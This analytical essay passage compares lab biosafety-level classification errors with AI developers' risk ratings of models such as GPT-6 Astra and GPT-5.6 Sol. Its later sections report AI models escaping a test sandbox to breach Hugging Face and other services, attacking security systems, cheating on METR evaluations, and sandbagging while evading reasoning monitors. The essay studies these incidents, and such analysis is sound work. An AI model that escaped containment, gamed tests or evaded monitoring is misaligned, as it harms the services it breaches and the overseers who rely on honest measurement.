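GAO examined the agencies' procedures but did not check whether staff followed them, so its audit cannot show whether the agencies rated projects correctly. It recommended that the department publish more about its reviews, including the outcomes and the total number of higher-risk projects. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. In 2023, GAO also asked the department to develop standard terms so that reviewers would identify risky proposals consistently, but the department had not done so by December 2025. Vague terms let self-interested applicants rate their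 projects too low, but they also cause honest reviewers to disagree.

Finding the error rate would require an independent review of a random sample of the projects that NIH did not refer. The 2026 federal policy allows audits of negative answers, and these audits could provide such a review if the auditors choose projects at random and publish their findings.

Reports of rule-breaking would be less informative. Institutions must tell NIH about significant violations of its Guidelines, which can include work at a lower containment level than their biosafety committee approved. But using more containment than necessary doesn't violate the Guidelines, so even a complete count of violations would show errors in only one direction. It would also miss cases where the committee chose too low a level and everyone followed its decision.

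Well-known disputes don't settle the question either. Critics say that the Wuhan Institute of Virology did some coronavirus work at BSL-2 that should have been done at a higher biosafety level, and NIH questioned whether Boston University should have sought federal review of a 2022 experiment on the COVID-19 virus. These are two contested cases that are well known because of the controversy, so they are a poor guide to how ordinary committees behave.

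### The NIH list of 2025

In 2025, two groups of NIH officials judged the same projects and reached different conclusions. Their reviews followed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated May 7, announced that research meeting the order's definition would pause until a new policy was ready.

In June, NIH (2025) gave everyone it funded until the end of the month to search their own projects for work that met the definition. In a separate notice, NIH (2025) said it would end its support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend the rest.

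NIH leaders also asked NIAID to identify projects that might fall under the definition. According to an NIH statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH called that judgement inappropriate. Matthew Memoli, its principal deputy director, ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

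In July, NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025), an American magazine, reports that the list drew wide criticism, including from opponents of gain-of-function research. They objected that the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public.

The wording of the order made a wide search likely. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* quotes a definition with two parts. The first covers any disease-causing agent made more harmful or more transmissible, and the second lists outcomes that could have "significant societal consequences". An experiment that makes a fungus slightly more harmful to mice could meet the first part while posing little danger to society. Whether it met the second was a matter of judgement, which NIAID staff had tried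 to exercise.

The staff and Memoli were partly answering different questions. The staff tried to decide which projects were dangerous, while Memoli wanted to pause every project that might be. In the cutoff model, he used a much lower cutoff, so a harmless project could get a precautionary rating and be paused without anyone misjudging the science.

NIAID was funding the projects, so its staff may have wanted them to continue. Memoli's office had to show that it was obeying a presidential order, and an unnecessary pause would mainly hurt the researchers. Neither side was a neutral external check, and their disagreement alone does not show which of them was wrong.

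The criticism from opponents of gain-of-function research is more persuasive. They usually want tighter controls, so they had little reason to defend harmless projects unless they thought the list had gone too far. Their objection suggests that the full list over-classified some of the bacterial and fungal work, but it does not show that the staff were right about every project they removed.

The pause also lasted longer than "temporary" might suggest, since NIH did not lift it when the new federal policy arrived in July 2026. If one project in 40 might be dangerous, a pause of a few weeks is a precaution that does little harm, but a pause of a year or more can end a study.

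### The recombinant DNA rules of 1976

The best-known case of over-classification in biology began in 1974, when Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that their own work could be dangerous, for example that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. After a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975, NIH issued the first version of its Guidelines in June 1976.

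The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which resembled today's biosafety levels. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, so that any that escaped would struggle to survive. Putting random pieces of primate DNA into *E. coli* required either a P4 laboratory and a weakened strain, or a P3 laboratory and a strain whose weakness had been confirmed in animal tests. Laboratories now do most gene cloning in *E. coli* at BSL-1.

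NIH relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978 and again from 1980. By the early 1980s, most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. Researchers had found that the strain survives poorly in the human gut and is very hard to turn into a dangerous microbe. In 1979, NIH scientists reported a direct test of one of the original fears. They put DNA from polyoma virus, which causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus.

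In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the interests of scientists and the new biotechnology industry, as well as evidence, helped drive the relaxation of the 1976 containment levels for gene cloning. A reduction in containment therefore does not by itself prove that the old level was wrong. But decades of gene cloning at low containment have not produced the epidemics people feared, which is strong evidence that the 1976 levels were too high for most of this work.

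The original decision was still reasonable. In 1976, nobody knew how likely the feared outcomes were, and slowing research for a few years was a small sacrifice to find out. The rules would have done much more damage if NIH had kept them after the evidence changed.

The episode is also weak evidence of how laboratories rate their own work. NIH set the levels, so a university that followed them in 1976 was classifying its work correctly, even though the rule now looks excessive. Researchers who thought the rule too strict had a reason to look for ways around it, so a high required level could even lead to under-classification.

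### Other high levels that come from the rules

Some rules require laboratories to choose the higher level when they are unsure. Austria's Genetic Engineering Act, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 7 GTG Feststellungsverfahren*, requires the higher level's precautions in cases of doubt, unless the operator can justify weaker ones to the authority's satisfaction. In the cutoff model, this lowers the laboratory's cutoff without raising any penalty. The rule over-classifies some harmless work by design, but the operator can correct that by supplying evidence.

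Committees of Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2019), recommended a similar default for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a whole wild population. Such work would normally start at level 3, with a possible reduction during the approval process. The committees' reason was that gene drives could irreversibly change or wipe out whole populations. The default would probably be too high for some laboratory experiments, but the harm from setting it too low could be permanent.

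A high rating can also follow from legal categories more than from the hazard. In 2002, the ZKBS rated a weakened measles virus with an added gene for a fluorescent protein as risk group 2. Weakened measles strains could be rated group 1 when manufacturers used them to make vaccines. But this strain was not licensed as a vaccine in Germany, and the commission also thought the added gene meant it no longer counted as a vaccine strain. The commission did not argue that the fluorescent protein made the virus more dangerous.

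Countries sometimes treat the same organism differently. Germany's ZKBS recommended level 3 for two HIV projects in 2002, whereas the US manual recommends a BSL-2 facility with BSL-3 practices for growing research quantities of HIV. The national scales do not match exactly, so the precautions may differ less than the level numbers do. Still, a German laboratory that used level 3 for HIV was following its national reviewers, even if an American committee would have found that level excessive.

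Rule-makers also revise levels as they gain experience. The 2020 edition of the US manual lowered the recommended level for West Nile virus from BSL-3 to BSL-2. By then the virus had been established in the United States for about two decades, and containing it at BSL-3 protected the public less than it had when the virus was new to the country. A committee that still required BSL-3 after the change would be over-classifying by the new standard, perhaps only because it had not updated its rating.

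A rating that was correct at approval can become too high or too low without any change in the laboratory. German operators therefore have to review their risk assessments regularly, and the *ZKBS-Newsletter* (2024), a notice from Lower Saxony's state inspectorate (Gewerbeaufsicht Niedersachsen), alerts them to changes in the official ratings of organisms.

The German biologists' association VBIO (2018) complained that the ZKBS and a federal committee on biological agents had repeatedly classified the same organisms differently. Neither body pays for a laboratory's containment, so these disagreements are good evidence that ratings vary for reasons unrelated to cost. They also make it harder to call a laboratory's rating wrong, since it could match one body's rating and still appear wrong by the other's standards.

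Some complaints about over-classification are really about paperwork. DECHEMA (2026), a German society for chemical engineering and biotechnology, objects that Germany requires detailed records for level 1 work, which the law defines as work with no expected risk to people or the environment. It names seven European countries, including Denmark and the Netherlands, that do not require such records. The complaint does not show that anyone put the work at the wrong level. Heavy paperwork at level 1 slightly weakens the incentive to rate low, because laboratories avoid less work by choosing level 1 over level 2.

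### Why investigations and complaints point in opposite directions

There is much less evidence that laboratories themselves set biosafety levels too high. Gillum and Vogel described committees choosing controls they could defend to an auditor, but did not count over-classified projects. A laboratory that uses BSL-3 for BSL-2 work has no resulting accident or violation to report, so the error would normally not appear in official records.

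Under-classification is better documented because inspectors look for it. Most evidence of over-classification comes from researchers, biosafety staff and their associations, who have to follow the extra precautions. They have little reason to complain about a level that is too low, since it saves them time and money. One exception is an anonymous commenter who told ABSA International that institutions lower levels to cut production costs.

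| Evidence | Error it mainly reveals | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| National reviewers' decisions | Either, if they publish the level the applicant proposed | Work that nobody submits |
| Inspections | Laboratories rating too low | Ratings that are too high, and low-class work that inspectors seldom visit |
| Reports of violations | Containment below the approved level | Ratings that are too high, and low levels that a committee approved |
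| Number of projects in a high-risk category | Neither, without a second review of the rest | Projects wrongly left out, and those that researchers made safer first |
| Complaints from researchers and biosafety staff | Levels that are too high | Low ratings that suit the people involved |
| Later relaxation of a rule | Rule-makers setting levels too high | Laboratories' own errors |

The evidence shows that laboratories under-classify some work and that rule-makers have over-classified some, but it does not show which error laboratories make more often. There is also no good evidence that cost explains the low ratings inspectors found, because none of the official reports compares laboratories that would have to pay for a higher level with those that could get it cheaply.

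Minutes of biosafety committee meetings could provide new data. GAO notes that NIH now expects institutions it funds for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to post the minutes of meetings held since June 1, 2025. The minutes should record the committee's reasoning, including its risk assessments. Where they also give the level that the investigator proposed, researchers could count how often committees raised or lowered it.

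Such a count would still miss changes that an investigator and a biosafety officer agreed on before the meeting. It would also compare the investigator with a committee that the institution appoints, so both might err in the same direction. Researchers could avoid this by sending identical descriptions of invented experiments to committees with spare BSL-3 space and committees with none. If the committees without space chose BSL-2 more often, cost would be a likely explanation, and an independent panel's rating of the same experiments would show which group was closer to the right level.

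## Which way AI developers' ratings err

An AI rating is easier for outsiders to check than a laboratory's biosafety level. They can rarely repeat a laboratory's experiment, but an outside tester with access to an AI model can run new tests months after the developer rated it. Outside testers have done this for several OpenAI models, and their results mostly support the company's ratings. There is less evidence on other developers' ratings, and some models came out without a published rating.

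### Ratings since 2025

The table covers ratings that moved a developer to a new level and later ratings that outsiders have tested. "Not ruled out" marks a precautionary rating.

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for weapons risk | Not ruled out | Still ambiguous in February 2026, by Anthropic's account |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Not ruled out | OpenAI still called this rating precautionary for Astra in September 2026 |
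| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Not ruled out | OpenAI gave its successors the same rating or a higher one |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, cybersecurity | Tests reached High but did not show Critical | Failed every attempt at a hard British test in December |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Not ruled out | OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 |
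| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Shown, according to OpenAI | Passed the British test |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Same level as its predecessor | Passed the British test |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) said the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but had not determined whether it did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) likewise reported no definitive evidence that the agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks, would help a novice cause severe biological harm.

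Four of these models were rated at a level their developer had not assigned before, and all four ratings began as precautions. OpenAI has confirmed only Astra's rating. The other three could still be right, and in the cutoff model a precaution can be a sound decision even if it proves unnecessary.

Other developers are harder to place in the table. Anthropic's current policy defines no level above ASL-3, so a more capable Claude model cannot receive a higher rating. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning score for help with weapons, which Google sets below the threshold itself. In November, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of Google's thresholds. xAI's 2025 framework sets limits on certain test scores and defines no levels.

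Three well-known models from 2025 had no published rating when they came out:

| Model | What the developer published at release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | No rating of dangerous abilities |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | A description of tests for weapons and cyber risks, but no level from Meta's own framework |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | No safety documentation until August |

These companies may have rated newer models since. A missing rating also says nothing about how dangerous the model was.

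### Why the biology ratings remain unconfirmed

OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber rating in 25 days, but 14 months after ChatGPT agent it was still rating models High in biology as a precaution. The main reason is that cyber ability is easier to test directly. Testers can point a model at a real browser and see within days whether it breaks in. To learn whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, they would need to watch novices attempt comparable but harmless laboratory work with and without the model.

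OpenAI relies mostly on written questions instead. The table gives Astra's results from its system card, counting refusals as successes.

| Test | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 63% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 45% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 90% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 63% |

The thresholds come from experts' scores on the same questions. Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High, but acknowledged that laboratory studies might eventually change this. It also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to distinguish one model from the next.

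A model that answers like an expert may still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that later tested Astra's refusals, also examined GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), SecureBio concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. The High threshold concerns novices, so this finding doesn't settle the rating either.

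The biology ratings are therefore the most likely cases of over-classification in the table. If the laboratory studies eventually show little benefit to novices, OpenAI will have unnecessarily restricted biologists' use of its models for more than a year. That would be a burdensome precaution, but probably still a reasonable one given the harm it was meant to prevent.

### How OpenAI reached the Critical rating

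OpenAI moved quickly on Astra. After a few days of surprising test results, it concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

Over the next three weeks OpenAI looked for stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, which would make the score weaker evidence, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The last piece of evidence was Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating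 system, described earlier.

The second test is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI wanted a high rating for publicity, since a company with that aim could have stopped at 100%.

The rating is most open to question because of how the threshold is worded. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's announcement describes success against one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many". The assessments were also "expert-led", and the announcement gives no detail on how far the experts guided the model.

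### What outside testers found

Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, gave Astra and Sol the same 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. On a separate set of long attack scenarios, Astra averaged a 59% success rate and Sol 27%. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device.

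But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating, which is defined by attacks on hardened targets. Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened" than OpenAI used for "hardened", or OpenAI may have given the model more time and computing power. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests, so it had little reason to play down a conclusion that OpenAI had already announced.

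The best external check came three months later from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that pays nothing towards OpenAI's safeguards. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed, and did not deliberately leave a way in, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The builders of such tests ordinarily plant a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, but in this one a model had to discover its own route.

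| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

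AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that both Astra models could compromise a more secure network without human help, and describes this as a rapid advance since April. The results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. They are most relevant to the second way a model can qualify as Critical, which is by carrying out a new attack on a hardened target without human help. OpenAI's published evidence was thinnest on this point.

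Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three important limits of the test: AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Switching off the safeguards doesn't weaken the rating, because a capability rating describes what a model can do before anyone restrains it. The lack of defenders and the head start do weaken it somewhat, since a well-defended company would have people watching for intruders. Even so, 23 successes in 23 completed runs are unlikely to be luck, and it is hard to argue that OpenAI over-classified either model by much.

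### What the results imply about GPT-5.6 Sol

Sol is the more useful case for detecting under-classification, because OpenAI considered the Critical rating and decided against it. OpenAI's main evidence was an open-ended test in which Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software. Sol found promising leads and turned some into partial attacks, but it never produced a complete one. OpenAI thought Sol searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work.

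Sol's failure is weaker evidence if the test was likely to miss the danger, and OpenAI conceded when it previewed Sol in June that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". AISI's result strengthens the evidence because it comes from a different kind of test, run by a different organisation. Sol failed where both Astra models succeeded, so OpenAI's line between High and Critical matches a real gap in ability.

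AISI's earlier tests of Sol are consistent with this. In July, Sol completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On another network with somewhat better security, it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts but never finished. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small businesses with weak security if it was already inside the network and someone told it to attack.

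The December result can't prove that Sol lacked the ability altogether. If Sol had 12 attempts, as the Astra models did, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not say how often a model must succeed, and an attacker who can make 20 attempts needs only one to work.

AISI had also wrongly expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer" (Shanklin 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). AISI saves no money by underestimating a model, so its surprise is good evidence that people can underestimate AI systems honestly, because the systems are improving so fast.

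### The model OpenAI underestimated

The closest thing to a documented under-rating involves a model that OpenAI never released. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Constantin's paraphrase of its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do.

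The breach could mean that OpenAI rated the model too low, or that it rated the model correctly and monitored it too little. OpenAI does not seem to have published a rating for the model, so outsiders cannot be sure which. If the model belonged at Critical, the framework required safeguards during development, and failing to recognise that it belonged there would be under-classification. The breach alone doesn't show that the model belonged at Critical, because a model can also break into a company whose defences are weak.

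The published evidence points more to the scope of the monitoring than to a wrong rating. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Because coverage depended on the type of work, a model correctly rated High could still have gone unmonitored.

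OpenAI's later actions fit this explanation. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. It did not raise Sol's rating, and again treated Sol as High when it released an updated version in August. OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, it already had adequate protection but had not applied it to this work.

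OpenAI may also have misjudged what the model was inclined to do, which capability ratings do not measure. With its production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs of a simulation based on the test that led to the breach. Astra never did, despite its higher capability rating. OpenAI's July system card describes a milder incident at AISI, in which Sol, given an impossible task, ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert. A company that used only capability ratings to decide what to monitor would have watched Astra more closely than Sol, even though Sol was more likely to break out.

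Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, offered another explanation, that OpenAI had relied on a single assessment at the start of the test (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long-running task can create new risks as the model gains access to more tools, so Alabi thought each such change should prompt a new assessment. Biosafety has a similar problem when an experiment changes after a committee has approved it.

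### Did cost explain the missing monitoring?

Monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored, so OpenAI saved money by leaving some work unmonitored. If the unmonitored test used $10 million of computing (an invented figure), monitoring it would have cost $2 million. Experts estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach cost between $4 million and $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Assuming that was the only loss and monitoring would certainly have prevented the breach, monitoring would have been worth buying only if the chance of a breach was above 50% on the low estimate, or 13% on the high one.

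The true loss was surely much larger, since OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and rebuilt much of its research network. If the loss was $100 million, the same monitoring would have paid for itself at a 2% chance of a breach. So cost could explain the decision only if OpenAI thought a breach was very unlikely or did not foresee how expensive it would be. Either would be the kind of underestimate Pachocki described.

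No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI proposed wider monitoring and was turned down because of the cost. Pachocki's account describes an honest mistake, but it is the company's own account, paraphrased by a reporter. Cost may have contributed without anyone openly weighing it, because people tend to ask for less proof that a precaution is unnecessary when it is expensive. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". His company was the victim, but his criticism seems fair because OpenAI already monitored its other high-risk work.

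Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic discovered that its own models had breached real systems during tests. The two companies may have made similar mistakes because the risk was hard to foresee, or because both faced the same temptation to save on monitoring.

### Low ratings with little outside checking

Cybersecurity has received most of the outside attention, so an under-rating is more likely to go uncorrected in other categories. OpenAI rates Astra below High in AI self-improvement. The framework defines High as roughly the point where a model gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That supports a rating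 below Critical, but a model could fall well short of full automation and still meet the threshold for High.

Sol cheated so often in METR's tests, by exploiting bugs or using forbidden methods, that METR did not consider its usual measurement of the model robust. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is if testers count the result, or less capable if they throw out a task that the model could have completed honestly.

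OpenAI based its decision that Astra falls below Critical in biology on four tests of skills related to designing dangerous microbes. Astra missed every threshold, sometimes by a wide margin. In one test, which asked models to predict how well certain coronaviruses enter animal cells, it scored at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI acknowledges that these thresholds are hard to set. It used internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set three of them, and it expects to change the thresholds.

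OpenAI also retired an older test after finding problems with it. Models had to pick the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, but the instructions didn't say that there was only one. Some unfinished versions of a model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test software. Astra scored zero on this test and Sol scored 7.6%, which is odd because Astra is newer and generally stronger.

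Deliberate underperformance would be harder to find. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without being caught, the model could evade the systems that read its reasoning. OpenAI saw this only when it asked for it, and there is no evidence that Astra lowered its biology scores. Still, this ability makes a low score from Astra less reassuring than one from an earlier model.

### The ratings nobody sees

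A developer that gives a model an unusually high rating has good reason to announce it, because it must explain the resulting delays and restrictions. A low rating usually gets a few lines in a long technical document, and when a developer skips a rating, there is no record of it. People who judge developers by their announcements will therefore see mostly cautious ratings.

Developers' announcements can hide under-classification. Suppose 20 dangerous models should be rated high. Developers rate 8 of them high, rate 7 too low and never rate the other 5. They also rate 2 harmless models high as a precaution. If developers announce only high ratings, the announcements cover 8 models rated correctly and 2 rated too high. They show no under-classification, although 12 of the 20 dangerous models lack the rating they need.

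Outside testing can have the same bias. OpenAI gave AISI early access to Sol, and a developer with something to hide would be less likely to do that. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because testers don't need the developer's permission. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that the best of these models had narrowed their gap with the frontier, which had been 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI warned that these models might not match the most recent jumps in cyber ability. But if one of them caught up with GPT-5.3-Codex within six months, its developer would have had to consider a High cyber rating by August 2026.

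### A larger sample from New York

A New York City hiring law offers a larger sample of organisations that decide for themselves whether a costly rule covers them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own tool does.

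Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audits and for the notices that employers must give candidates. They found 13 notices and 18 audits, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

That does not mean 95% were breaking the law. Some employers probably used no such tool, and others may have used one with too little influence on the decision for the law to cover it. An outsider looking at a website cannot distinguish these employers from one that uses a covered tool and posts nothing. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit proves neither compliance nor evasion.

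A later state audit, the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), gives more reason for suspicion. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those employers may have had a good defence, but the difference shows that the count depends heavily on how thorough the review is.

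In the cutoff model, the New York employers had a strong incentive to stay silent. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation, and the agency received very few complaints, so S and d were small. Publishing an audit could also give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim. The employers' silence is consistent with this incentive, but it could also mean that the law covers few of them.

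The 5% figure can't be used to estimate how many AI developers under-rate their models. Most employers buy their hiring tools and may not understand them well, while developers build and test their own models. Journalists, rivals and government testers also watch the few leading developers closely. An employer's choice not to publish an audit attracts almost no attention, whereas OpenAI's decision about one safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex led to a public dispute. But developers have more freedom than employers in one way, because they both write the thresholds and judge whether their models have crossed them.

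New York shows why counting published documents is a poor way to measure under-classification. A better method would be to run the same test on every comparable model, whatever its developer has published. AISI expects to test other laboratories' frontier models, and Zero Energy would suit this purpose. If a model with a low cyber rating, or none, broke into the network as reliably as Astra did, that would be much stronger evidence of under-classification than anything in the present record.
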